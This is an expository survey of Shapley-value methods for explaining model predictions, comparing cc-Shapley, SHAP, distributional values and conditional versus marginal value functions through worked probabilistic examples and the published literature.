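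The shares can even have the opposite sign to the change in probability. For the patient with the large breakfast, cc-Shapley gives breakfast 0 and leaves the glucose reading at +0.169, although the probability of diabetes fell by 0.127.

Martin and Haufe prove that a variable's cc-Shapley value is zero whenever the graph d-separates it from the target without conditioning on any other variable. Conditioning on a common effect can open a path between its causes, but intervening on the effect can't, because intervening deletes the arrows from the causes into the effect. If the graph is faithful, every variable independent of the target is d-separated from it, so cc-Shapley has the statistical association property.

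A much simpler method also has that property: scoring each variable by its step when it is revealed first. This gives the alarm 0.426 and the power cut 0 without a causal graph. Martin and Haufe reject this method because it misses variables that are informative only together. Their example, a target that is the product of two fair bits, doesn't show this, because learning that one bit is 1 raises the probability that the product is 1 from 0.25 to 0.5. The two coin flips from earlier do show the problem, since both would score zero. The flips' cc-Shapley values are 0.25 each, the same as their ordinary Shapley values, because both flips are causes of the target and intervening on a flip is equivalent to observing it.

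Intervening can also remove dependence that an explanation should take into account. Suppose the two exact copies of the target from earlier are separate, perfect tests for a disease. If we condition on the first test's result, the second test contributes nothing. But if we set the first result by intervention, it provides no information about the disease, so the second test still contributes its full 0.5. Each test therefore gets a cc-Shapley value of 0.5, and the two values add up to twice the actual change.

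### Tests on simulated and real data

To check how intervening behaves beyond small examples, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features and a target. In each model they estimated how strongly one feature, $X_1$, predicts the target by itself, after conditioning on a second feature, $X_2$, and after intervening on $X_2$. They inferred the graph for the interventions from the data. Where $X_2$ was mainly a common effect on the paths between $X_1$ and the target, conditioning on $X_2$ usually changed the coefficient of $X_1$ a lot, while intervening barely changed it.

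A second simulation added a causal effect of body mass index (BMI) on diabetes, with the probability of diabetes rising from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at a BMI of 35. BMI and diabetes both raise two measures of blood sugar. High BMIs still got negative Shapley values, because a high BMI partly explains high blood sugar and so makes diabetes less likely once the blood sugar readings are known. The cc-Shapley value of BMI equals the change in the prediction from learning BMI alone, which is positive for high BMIs.

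In their example with real data, Martin and Haufe used concentrations of eight interacting cell proteins whose causal relations earlier research had mapped. They sorted the concentrations into three levels and predicted the level of one protein, PKA. High levels of another protein, PKC, predict slightly more PKA when PKC is the only input. PKC's Shapley values were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values remained slightly positive. For a third protein, Jnk, both methods agreed with the analysis of Jnk alone.

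These tests show that cc-Shapley removes the effect it was designed to remove. They are weaker evidence that its scores are correct, because there is no independent measure of each protein's importance. The protein scores also come from data generated by a model fitted to the measurements, so any error in the assumed graph affects the scores. The method needs a complete causal graph without hidden common causes, which researchers seldom have.

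### Bearing on belief and influence on the target

The negative share for the power cut makes sense as an explanation of a belief. Someone about to call the police because of the alarm should change their mind on learning about the power cut. An explanation that gave the alarm +0.213 and the power cut zero would leave out the reason a ringing alarm is no cause for concern tonight. Henrion and Druzdzel treat this kind of reasoning as correct probabilistic inference that an explanation should make clear to the user.

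Haufe and colleagues have other uses in mind, such as finding flaws in models, discovering unknown relationships and choosing what to change in the world. For these purposes, giving a suppressor a share can be misleading. A high score for gender might lead readers to conclude that a model discriminates when it only uses gender to correct another measurement. In the example with the disturbance, the best prediction is $X_1-X_2$, which equals the target and is therefore statistically independent of $X_2$. Haufe and colleagues think such cases raise the question of what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

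cc-Shapley measures how informative a variable is about the target when someone has fixed the context from outside. Although it gives suppressors a score of zero, its other scores don't measure influence on the target. The alarm, for example, gets 0.213 even though it has no influence on whether there is a burglary. The scores help avoid some false conclusions about associations, but they don't show how the evidence led to this prediction or what would change the target.

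One compromise is to report the standalone and interaction parts of each share separately. In the alarm example, the alarm contributes +0.426 by itself, the power cut contributes 0 by itself, and their interaction is −0.426. Splitting the interaction equally gives the Shapley values of +0.213 and −0.213. Listing all three numbers shows that the power cut matters only in combination with the alarm, and they add up to the total change of zero. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, develop a related decomposition for population-level scores, which splits each feature's importance into a standalone contribution, a part due to interactions and a part due to dependence between features.

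### What a share of zero shows

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) compares precise definitions of an irrelevant variable, which it calls nulls. A variable is marginally null if it is independent of the target, conditionally null if it is independent of the target given all the other inputs, and causally null if intervening on it leaves the target's distribution unchanged. The alarm example and the earlier chain, whose arrows run towards the target, show that a variable can be null under one definition but not another.

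| | Power cut | Alarm | Far, in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginally null | Yes | No | No |
| Conditionally null | No | No | Yes |
| Causally null | Yes | Yes | No |

A nonzero Shapley value shows that revealing the variable changed the prediction in at least one position in the order. Because all three variables have nonzero values in the cases worked out above, such a value doesn't establish that a variable is relevant in any particular one of these senses.

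Raskutti and colleagues point out that a Shapley value of zero doesn't imply that every step is zero, since steps can cancel, as they did for the woman's gender in the admissions example. Explaining away can also make steps cancel. Suppose power cuts now happen with probability 0.5 and attract burglars, so that the probability of a burglary is 0.4 during a power cut and 0.2 otherwise. The alarm again rings exactly when there is a power cut, a burglary or both.

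The prior probability of a burglary is 0.3. A power cut alone raises it to 0.4, the alarm alone raises it to 0.5, and both together raise it to 0.4. The power cut contributes +0.1 when it comes first and −0.1 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is zero even though power cuts double the risk of burglary. Its cc-Shapley value is +0.1. Raskutti and colleagues show that cancellation can also occur with a causal version of the Shapley value, but they don't claim that it is common in practice.

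MinShap, a recent method, uses the smallest step instead of the average. When the value function measures how well a model predicts across a population, extra information never lowers the value, so positive and negative steps can't cancel. For MinShap to identify conditionally null variables, a variable that adds nothing to one set of inputs must also add nothing to any larger set.

Explaining away violates this condition. In the original alarm example, the power cut adds nothing by itself but improves predictions once the alarm is known, so MinShap would give it a score of zero. In simulations by Raskutti and colleagues where features mattered only through their interactions, MinShap gave every feature zero.

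## Averaging over all orders gives the Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who earn something together might divide it. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) gives the example of traders who each own one glove. A pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worthless. Suppose one trader has a left glove and two have right gloves. All three can earn a dollar together, and so can the owner of the left glove with either of the others.

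Shapley lets the traders arrive one at a time, with all orders equally likely. Each trader's value is the average amount by which their arrival raises the group's earnings. The owner of the left glove adds a dollar unless they arrive first, so their value is 2/3. Each owner of a right glove adds a dollar only by arriving second, just after the left glove's owner. This happens in one order out of six, so their value is 1/6. In a competitive market, right gloves would be worth nothing because there are too many of them.

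If we replace the traders with observations and the earnings with a prediction, we get the average step over all orders.

### The formula and its weights

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ inputs and $P_i(\pi)$ the set of inputs revealed before input $i$ in the order $\pi$. The Shapley value of $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})-v(P_i(\pi))\Big],$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders. Game theorists usually require $v(\varnothing)=0$, whereas a prediction starts from its prior. Subtracting the prior from every $v(S)$ meets this requirement without changing any step.

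A step depends only on which inputs came before it, so we can group the orders by that set. If the set is $S$, its members can come in $|S|!$ sequences before $i$, and the remaining inputs can come in $(n-|S|-1)!$ sequences after it. This gives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Delta_i(S).$$

The weight is also $\frac1n$ divided by the number of sets of size $|S|$ that don't contain $i$, because $i$ is equally likely to be in any position and, given its position, every set of the right size is equally likely to come before it. With ten inputs, the step from the prior has weight 1/10, while the step after any particular set of four has weight 1/1,260.

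In the infection example, contact has a weight of 1/3 for coming first, 1/6 for coming after each single test and 1/3 for coming last:

$$\tfrac13(0.200)+\tfrac16(0.294)+\tfrac16(0.324)+\tfrac13(0.139)\approx0.216.$$

Test $A$ gets 0.400 and test $B$ gets 0.223, and the three shares add up to the full 0.839.

### Why this is the average of sequential attributions

The bracket in the first formula is the step contribution of $i$ in the order $\pi$. With $v(S)=P(Y=1\mid x_S)$, the average of the sequential-conditioning attributions over all orders is therefore the Shapley value of the game $v$. Gosiewska and Biecek prove the same result for Break Down by starting from the second formula and expanding each weight into the orders it counts. Both arguments hold however $v$ fills in the unknown inputs, so two value functions can give different Shapley values for the same prediction.

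The mean step over a random sample of orders is therefore an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value. If every order is equally likely to be drawn, the expected step of $i$ in a single draw is $\phi_i$, so the expected mean over any number of draws is also $\phi_i$. The mean of a small sample may still be far from $\phi_i$.

The version with two tests, no contact history and a prior of 0.5 has only two orders, so no sampling is necessary. Averaging each test's contribution over both orders gives 0.286 for test $A$ and 0.186 for test $B$, which add up to the total rise of 0.473, apart from rounding.

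### Equal shares of every interaction

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, arrive at the Shapley value without mentioning orders at first. They give every set of inputs $W$ a number $I(W)$, the part of the change $v(W)-v(\varnothing)$ that the smaller sets inside $W$ don't account for. For a single input, this is its step when it comes first, and for a pair, it is the interaction with nothing else revealed. They divide each $I(W)$ equally among the members of $W$ and prove that each input's shares add up to its Shapley value.

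In the infection example, the three single steps and the three pairwise interactions add up to 1.118, so the three-way interaction is $0.839-1.118=-0.279$. Each input's share has three parts, which come from its single step, its pairwise interactions and the three-way interaction.

| | Step if first | Half of its two pairs | Third of the triple | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact $C$ | 0.200 | +0.109 | −0.093 | 0.216 |
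| Test $A$ | 0.400 | +0.093 | −0.093 | 0.400 |
| Test $B$ | 0.208 | +0.108 | −0.093 | 0.223 |

Štrumbelj and Kononenko justify the equal division by pointing out that an interaction would not exist without all of its members. That is a good reason for giving each member a share, but weaker as a reason for making the shares equal. In the smaller example, the interaction between the two tests is −0.227, and half of it goes to each test even though test $A$ is much stronger evidence than test $B$. If a rule subtracted more from $A$ and less from $B$, the attributions could still add up to the whole change in the prediction.

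### What the axioms require

The usual argument for equal division is that only the Shapley value satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.
- Linearity: the shares for $\alpha u+\beta v$ are $\alpha$ times the shares for $u$ plus $\beta$ times the shares for $v$.
- Nullity: an input whose steps are all zero gets zero.
- Symmetry: if two inputs have the same step after every set that contains neither of them, they get the same share.

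Any single order satisfies efficiency, linearity and nullity, but not symmetry. Efficiency holds because the intermediate values of $v$ cancel when the shares are added. Linearity holds because each share is a difference between two values of $v$. Nullity holds because each input's share is one of its own steps, which are all zero for a null input. Symmetry fails, for example, when two inputs are exact copies of the target. They have the same steps, but a single order gives 0.5 to the copy revealed first and nothing to the other.

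We can use the numbers $I(W)$ to prove that only one rule can satisfy the four axioms. If a value function equals $I(W)$ when all the members of $W$ are present and zero otherwise, inputs outside $W$ get zero by nullity. The members of $W$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets $I(W)/|W|$. Any value function is a constant plus a sum of functions of this form, so linearity determines the shares in every case.

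The proof also shows that symmetry and linearity together force an equal split of the interaction between tests $A$ and $B$. Symmetry is therefore a stronger assumption than it looks, because the axiom applies directly only to interchangeable inputs, and $A$ and $B$ aren't interchangeable.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, point out that averages that weight the orders unequally still satisfy the first three axioms. They add that symmetry holds only if all orders have equal weight. This is true for up to three inputs but not for four. The orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 4, 3 together contain the same eight steps as 1, 2, 4, 3 and 2, 1, 3, 4, so we could count the first two orders twice, leave out the other two and still get the Shapley value. Symmetry determines the weight of each set of predecessors, but not always the weight of each order.

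### When one input causes another

Frye and colleagues also question whether symmetry is desirable. Suppose a model uses an oven's dial setting and internal temperature to predict whether a cake will burn. If each determines the other exactly, they carry the same information, and symmetry gives them equal shares of the credit. But the dial setting causes the temperature, and Frye and colleagues argue that someone who knows this might want to give all the credit to the dial setting.

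This makes sense for a cook who wants to know where the trouble started. Someone studying how cakes burn might prefer to credit the temperature, since the dial affects the cake only through the temperature. Frye and colleagues allow for explanations in terms of either root causes or immediate causes, so knowing which input causes the other isn't enough to decide which should get the credit.

If the question is instead what we can infer about the cake from the evidence, equal shares seem reasonable. The dial and the thermometer support the prediction equally well, and either would be enough alone. The conditional value function depends only on the joint distribution, which would be the same if the temperature set the dial. I would therefore require symmetry for questions about inference but not about causes.

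### From Shapley to SHAP

Lloyd Shapley published the value in a 1953 paper. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, that paper used three axioms, and its version of symmetry required that relabelling the players not affect what they receive. Statisticians later applied the same average to regression. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, trace this use to a 1980 work by Lindeman and colleagues, which averages over all orders the improvement in $R^2$ from adding each variable.

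Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought the Shapley value to individual predictions in machine learning because earlier methods hid one input at a time and so missed redundant inputs, such as the laboratory result entered twice. Their example is "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one input is 1. If unknown inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the answer is 1 with probability 3/4 before either is known. Whichever input is revealed first raises this probability to 1, and averaging over both orders gives each input 1/8.

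The best-known version is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Its forerunner, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), describes its method as an extension of Štrumbelj's. Lundberg and Lee show that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a sum of one number per input, and they argue that these numbers should be Shapley values. Their value function is the model's expected output given the known inputs. If the model outputs a probability of $Y$, this matches sequential conditioning, although their approximations often treat the inputs as independent.

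The paper's first figure shows the steps for a single order. According to its caption, if the model is non-linear or its inputs are dependent, "the order in which features are added to the expectation matters", and SHAP averages over all orders. This is slightly too broad. With independent inputs, the non-linear model $x_1^2+x_2$ gives each variable the same step in every order, because it is a sum of separate effects.

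Lundberg and Lee replace the classic axioms with three properties. Local accuracy means the shares add up to the prediction, and missingness means an absent input gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input's steps all stay the same or grow, its share must not fall. They state that only the Shapley value has all three properties, based on Young's 1985 theorem. That theorem also assumes symmetry, which they consider redundant.

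The three properties don't imply symmetry, so the case for SHAP over a single order still depends on it. Revealing the inputs in one fixed order also has all three properties, because if all of an input's steps stay the same or grow, so does the one step that this order uses. But when two inputs are copies of the target, a fixed order gives one of them 0.5 and the other 0, instead of 0.25 each.

### What the average hides

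Each of the two coin flips in the parity example has a Shapley value of 0.25, and so does each of two exact copies of the target, although a coin flip contributes only when it is revealed second and a copy only when it is revealed first.

An average near zero can also hide large steps of opposite sign, as it did for the woman's gender in the admissions example. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-player game that has value 1 if exactly one player is present and 0 otherwise. Each player raises the value by 1 when arriving first and lowers it by 1 when arriving second, so both Shapley values are zero.

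Henry's fare on the Titanic showed the same thing less neatly. For Johnny, an eight-year-old boy in first class, the contributions of both class and fare can change sign with the order. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* advises caution with their small averages because the two inputs interact.

One remedy is to report how much the steps vary. Kargin (2005), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, proposes measuring this by the standard deviation of a player's step over random orders. In one of Kargin's three-player games, every player has a Shapley value of 20, but the standard deviations are 17.2, 15.2 and 12.4. In the infection example, the standard deviations are 0.071 for contact, 0.076 for test $A$ and 0.071 for test $B$.

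With two inputs, if one contributes $a$ when it comes first and $a+\delta$ when it comes second, where $\delta$ is the interaction, the standard deviation of its contribution is $|\delta|/2$. The standard deviation is therefore the same for both inputs, as Kargin also proves. It is 0.25 for both the copies and the coin flips, which shows that order matters in both cases. The cases differ in the sign of $\delta$, which the standard deviation doesn't capture.

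Kargin also uses the standard deviation to test for statistical significance. In a study of heart attacks, the incidence was 77% lower without smoking and three kinds of abnormal cholesterol. Smoking accounts for 21 of those percentage points, with a standard deviation of 11, and Kargin counts it as significant. Two of the cholesterol levels fail the test. But this standard deviation doesn't depend on the number of patients in the study. It would be the same with ten times as much data and the same incidence rates, so it can't show whether an effect is due to chance.

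Reporting interactions works well for two inputs. With more inputs, the interaction between two of them can depend on which others are already known, so averaging it can be misleading. Gosiewska and Biecek note that SHAP's interaction values are averages over orders. In the infection example, the interaction between the two tests is +0.092 before contact is known and −0.187 afterwards. The average, −0.048, suggests mild redundancy and hides the change of sign.

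A list of $I(W)$ for every set, together with the prior, is enough to reconstruct every $v(S)$, but it has $2^n-1$ entries, which is 7 for three inputs and 1,023 for ten. A shorter alternative is to print each input's first-place and last-place steps beside its average. This distinguishes the copies from the coin flips, but it omits contact's largest step, which occurs in the middle of an order.

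### Distributional values

Franceschi and colleagues keep more of the information by leaving the prediction as a probability distribution and defining a step as the change in a random draw from it. For a yes-or-no target, we can draw a random number between 0 and 1, forecast "yes" if it is no larger than the predicted probability, and use the same number before and after revealing an input. If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the forecast switches from "no" to "yes" for 40% of the numbers and never switches the other way.

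The distributional value of an input combines these switches over all orders. For two outcomes, this means averaging the rises and the falls in probability separately. The averaged rises minus the averaged falls give the ordinary Shapley value, and their sum is the chance that revealing the input changes the forecast.

| | Shapley value | Average rise | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
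| Coin flip in the parity example | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Power cut that attracts burglars | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Player in the two-player game | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This solves the cancellation problem, but it still doesn't distinguish the copies from the coin flips, because it no longer records where in the order a rise happened.

The method is more useful when the target has many classes. An ordinary Shapley value explains the probability of one class at a time, whereas a distributional value shows which class the probability came from. For example, it can show that an input has a 10% chance of switching the prediction from one species to another. Franceschi and colleagues tried this on a classifier for three species of iris. For about 80% of the training flowers, the ranking of the inputs differed from the one based on ordinary Shapley values, and in about a third of those cases the top input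 was different. There is no known correct ranking for these flowers, so the comparison doesn't show which ranking is better.

They also compared the words that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, predicted after "He works as a" and "She works as a", along with rephrased versions. Among roughly a hundred candidate words, changing the subject from male to female switched the prediction with probability 0.80. The most common switch, from "pilot" to "nurse", had probability 0.29. In the larger GPT2-XL, the prediction switched with probability 0.46.

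With three or more classes, such figures depend on how one draws the random predictions, although Franceschi and colleagues state that any exact way of drawing from the distributions would give the same result. They add random noise to each class's score and pick the highest, using the same noise before and after revealing the input. Suppose the probabilities of three classes change from 50%, 50% and 0% to 0%, 50% and 50%. Their procedure switches the prediction in two thirds of draws. If we instead draw one random number and divide the range from 0 to 1 among the classes in sequence, the prediction always switches. Both methods give each class its correct probability, so the chance that this input changes the prediction depends on the drawing method as well as the model.

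### Shapley effects

The Shapley values so far explain one prediction. Averaging them over a population doesn't measure how important an input is overall, because with conditioning the average is zero for every input. The average of $P(Y=1\mid X_S)$ over the population is the prior for any set $S$, so increases in the prediction for some people exactly offset decreases for others.

Shapley effects avoid this by using explained variance as the value function:

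$$v(S)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\big),$$

where $f(X)$ is the quantity to be explained. As with other measures of how well inputs predict across a population, no step is negative, so steps can't cancel. For the two medical tests with a prior of 0.5, we can take $f$ to be the infection status itself. Test $A$ alone explains 64% of its variance, test $B$ alone explains 36%, and both together explain 70%. Averaging over the two orders gives 49% to $A$ and 21% to $B$.

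Owen and Prieur recommend this measure for inputs that depend on each other. An older approach splits the variance into separate effects and interactions, but the usual version for dependent inputs requires conditions that even correlated normal variables don't meet. It can also give an input negative importance, ranking it below an input that has no effect.

An input can have a positive Shapley effect even if the function does not depend on it, provided it is correlated with an input that the function does depend on. Suppose $f(X)=x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normal variables with variance one and correlation $\rho$. Then $x_2$ explains $\rho^2$ of the variance when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley effect is $\rho^2/2$. When the correlation is perfect, each input gets half the variance. Owen and Prieur find equal shares reasonable in such cases because one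 could write $f$ as a function of either input alone.

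## Conditioning on evidence or replacing values at random

In that last example, $x_2$ received credit although the function ignores it. The main dispute about Shapley values in machine learning is whether such an input should get credit. The dispute concerns the value function rather than the averaging, and different value functions can give different Shapley values for the same prediction.

### Two ways to fill in unknown inputs

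Let $f(x)$ be the model's prediction when every input is known, and let $\bar S$ be the inputs outside $S$. The conditional and marginal value functions are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S],\qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})].$$

Both versions average $f$ over possible values of the unknown inputs. The conditional version weights those values by how likely they are given $x_S$. The marginal version draws them from the overall data, as if $x_S$ carried no information about them. Many papers call the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold", and the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold".

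In the example with two medical tests, a prior of 0.5 and no contact history, the probability of infection is 0.973 if both tests are positive and 0.692 if $A$ is positive and $B$ is negative. If we know only that $A$ is positive, $B$ is positive with probability 0.74, so the conditional version gives $0.74\times0.973+0.26\times0.692\approx0.900$. Among all patients, $B$ is positive half the time, so the marginal version gives $0.5\times0.973+0.5\times0.692\approx0.833$.

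| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Test $A$, if first | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| Test $A$, if second | 0.173 | 0.333 |
| Test $A$, Shapley value | 0.286 | 0.333 |
| Test $B$, if first | 0.300 | 0.140 |
| Test $B$, if second | 0.073 | 0.140 |
| Test $B$, Shapley value | 0.186 | 0.140 |

The conditional result of 0.900 is exactly the probability of infection given a positive $A$. This holds whenever $f(x)=P(Y=1\mid x)$, because averaging that probability over the unknown inputs, given the known ones, yields $P(Y=1\mid x_S)$. So only the conditional version is guaranteed to equal averaged sequential conditioning. The marginal steps are the same in both orders here because the numbers are symmetric. With a prior of 0.10, the marginal contribution of test $A$ would be 0.256 if it came first and 0.617 if it came second.

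Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two value functions agree only when the inputs are mutually independent. The tests don't meet this condition because they are independent only once we know the infection status.

Readers can't tell from the label "Shapley value" alone whether a value is conditional or marginal, because researchers have called each version standard. Olsen and Christensen (2026) call the conditional version standard in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, while Frye and colleagues called the marginal one standard. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular program for models built from decision trees, use marginal values by default, while the package shapr offers many ways to estimate conditional ones.

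### Inputs outside the Markov blanket

In the chain of far, middle and near, once near is known, the other two give no further information about the target, so $f$ is 0.9 if near is 1 and 0.1 if near is 0. If we learn only that middle is 1, the marginal version still samples near's value from its overall distribution, in which 0 and 1 are equally common, so the prediction stays at 0.5. Learning far doesn't change the prediction either, and learning that near is 1 raises it to 0.9 in every order. Near therefore receives 0.4 and the others receive 0, whereas under conditioning near receives 0.283, middle 0.083 and far 0.033.

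Near's marginal share also stays at 0.4 however much redundant evidence we collect, whereas its conditional share fell as we added middle and far. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, count this kind of change against the conditional version. In their example, the function is $x_1+x_3$, and $x_2$ is an unused copy of $x_3$. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_3$ are independent fair coin flips and all three values are 1. Without $x_2$, the other two inputs get 0.5 each. If we list $x_2$ as an input, $x_1$ keeps its 0.5, but $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 0.25 each. (Sivill and Flach state that the two copies would each get more than $x_1$, but they get less.)

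The documentation of pyAgrum, a Python library for Bayesian networks, shows the same contrast in a larger network. The target $Y$ has no children, so its parents $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Z$ form its Markov blanket. $X_0$ and $X_3$ are parents of $Z$, and $R$ is a child of $X_2$ and $Z$. The table gives each input's average absolute Shapley value in log-odds, from pyAgrum's *SHAP values, SHALL values*.

| Input | In the blanket? | Conditional | Marginal |
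|---|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | Yes | 0.546 | 0.642 |
| $X_2$ | Yes | 0.327 | 0.325 |
| $X_1$ | Yes | 0.253 | 0.307 |
| $X_3$ | No | 0.105 | 0 |
| $X_0$ | No | 0.062 | 0 |
| $R$ | No | 0.054 | 0 |

A companion page, pyAgrum's *Explaining a model*, attributes the three zeros to these variables lying outside the blanket, so replacing their values has no effect on $f$. Under conditioning, the three variables together receive about 16% of the total importance, because they carry information about $Z$ in the orders where $Z$ comes later. The conditional figures cover the whole training file and the marginal ones only its first 100 rows, so the small differences between the columns mean little, although the zeros would be the same for any rows.

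These zeros also require the inputs to include the whole blanket. If near were unobserved in the chain, $f$ would be the probability of $Y$ given far and middle, and middle's marginal share would be 0.2 instead of 0.

### Credit for inputs the function ignores

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version using the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where the two inputs are fair coin flips that always match. If both are 1, conditioning gives each input 0.25, although changing $x_2$ can't change the output. The marginal version gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

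Their argument is about causation within the program. The inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relations among the things those inputs describe. Setting a few inputs by hand leaves the joint distribution of the others unchanged, so the expected output is exactly the marginal value function, and no further causal knowledge is needed. Other methods intervene on the variables in the world instead. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that, unlike the shares from those methods, marginal shares include only an input's direct effect on the prediction and omit its indirect effects.

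Conditioning can credit an input that the model ignores without violating nullity, because that axiom is about the value function. In the example, learning $x_2$ first changes $v_{\text{cond}}$, so $x_2$ isn't null in the axiom's sense. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, propose a different axiom, Dummy, under which an input must get zero credit if $f$ never depends on it. They worry that an analyst auditing a model for fairness might wrongly conclude that it uses a characteristic it ignores. Their linear model of diabetes progression used three of ten inputs, but conditioning also credited the other seven.

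They also found a problem with estimating conditional values directly from rows of data. Their procedure goes through the inputs in order and, at each one, deletes every row whose value differs from the patient's. If each of the patient's values is unique in the data, the first deletion leaves only that patient. Whichever input comes first then gets the whole change in the prediction, and averaging over all orders gives every input an equal share. Treating similar values as matches helps, but the shares then depend on how similar the values have to be. The problem comes from estimation and wouldn't arise if the conditional distributions were known.

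Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, makes a more basic objection. For the function $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, whose inputs have mean zero, variance one and correlation $\rho$, the conditional share of $x_1$ is

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2).$$

In the earlier example of $x_1+3x_2$ with a correlation of 0.5 and both values equal to 1, conditioning gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and 2.5 to $x_2$. The marginal shares are 1 and 3, the same as the terms of the sum. Rozenfeld argues that conditioning treats correlation as causation in both directions at once, because setting either variable shifts the other.

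That would be a serious error if the steps were meant as effects of changing the inputs, but both shifts are correct as changes in what an observer should expect. Learning of either an infection or a positive test makes the other more likely, even though the test result doesn't cause the infection.

### Combinations that cannot occur

To compute marginal values, the software combines the known inputs of one case with the remaining inputs of another, and some of the combinations are impossible. Frye and colleagues point out that, in census data, this can pair the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband". Rozenfeld, who prefers marginal values, gives the example of a child under 16 with a driver's licence.

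Such people do not appear in the training data, so training does not constrain the model's predictions for them. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show how someone could exploit this. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its overall marginal share for sex was zero, but the conditional shares were similar for both networks. The new network apparently got much of the same information from the other inputs, so an auditor would have been wrong to take reassurance from the zero marginal share.

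A second test used synthetic data with 20 inputs, each a noisy reading of the same hidden bit. In 1% of cases, the outliers, the first five inputs read the opposite bit. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy, and a correct explanation should give those five inputs the five largest shares. The marginal version failed in about a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two thirds with the most noise. The conditional version failed far less often. The outliers are defined by breaking the usual correlations, so the test suits a method that takes correlations into account, but it still shows that marginal values can misidentify the reason for a correct prediction.

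Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, put this contrast into a theorem. They treat each kind of explanation as an operator, a rule that turns a model into a set of shares, and ask whether similar models get similar shares. For two models $f_1$ and $f_2$, conditional Shapley values satisfy

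$$\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi_i^{f_1}-\phi_i^{f_2})^2\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[(f_1(X)-f_2(X))^2\big].$$

If two models make nearly the same predictions on the data, their conditional shares are nearly the same too. This is not true of marginal shares in general. Two models can agree on every possible case and still have different marginal shares, because they can differ on combinations of values that never occur. Even when every combination is possible, models whose predictions differ only slightly can have very different marginal shares.

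One of their examples is the family of models

$$f_\alpha(x)=(1+\alpha)x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2+x_3,$$

where all inputs have mean zero, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are almost equal, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. All these models make almost the same predictions. The conditional shares of the first two inputs are always close to $x_1$ and $x_2$. The marginal shares are $(1+\alpha)x_1$ and $(1-\alpha)x_2$, so $x_2$ gets as much as $x_1$ when $\alpha=0$ and nothing when $\alpha=1$. This matters to American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants why. A bank that retrains its model on the same data could end up giving the same applicant different reasons.

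Someone who wants to explain the program can reply that the reasons should differ, since the model with $\alpha=1$ ignores $x_2$. Miroshnikov and colleagues also prove that marginal values are stable if the models are compared on the recombined cases as well. Whether marginal values count as unstable therefore depends on whether two models that agree on realistic data should count as the same.

Some researchers have proposed compromises between conditional and marginal explanations. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, argue that conditional explanations depend too much on the input distribution, and that marginal explanations depend too much on how the model behaves outside it. Their method, ManifoldShap, evaluates the model only on plausible data. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*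 (2022) proposes another value function with the same aim.

### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application, and that neither is right for every application. They call marginal values "true to the model" because they show which inputs the function responds to, and conditional values "true to the data" because they show which inputs are informative. Miroshnikov and colleagues agree that the choice depends on the application. Janzing and colleagues and Rozenfeld defend the marginal version, while Frye and colleagues defend the conditional one in both of their papers. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a method related to the marginal version that takes the values of unknown inputs from one fixed reference case.

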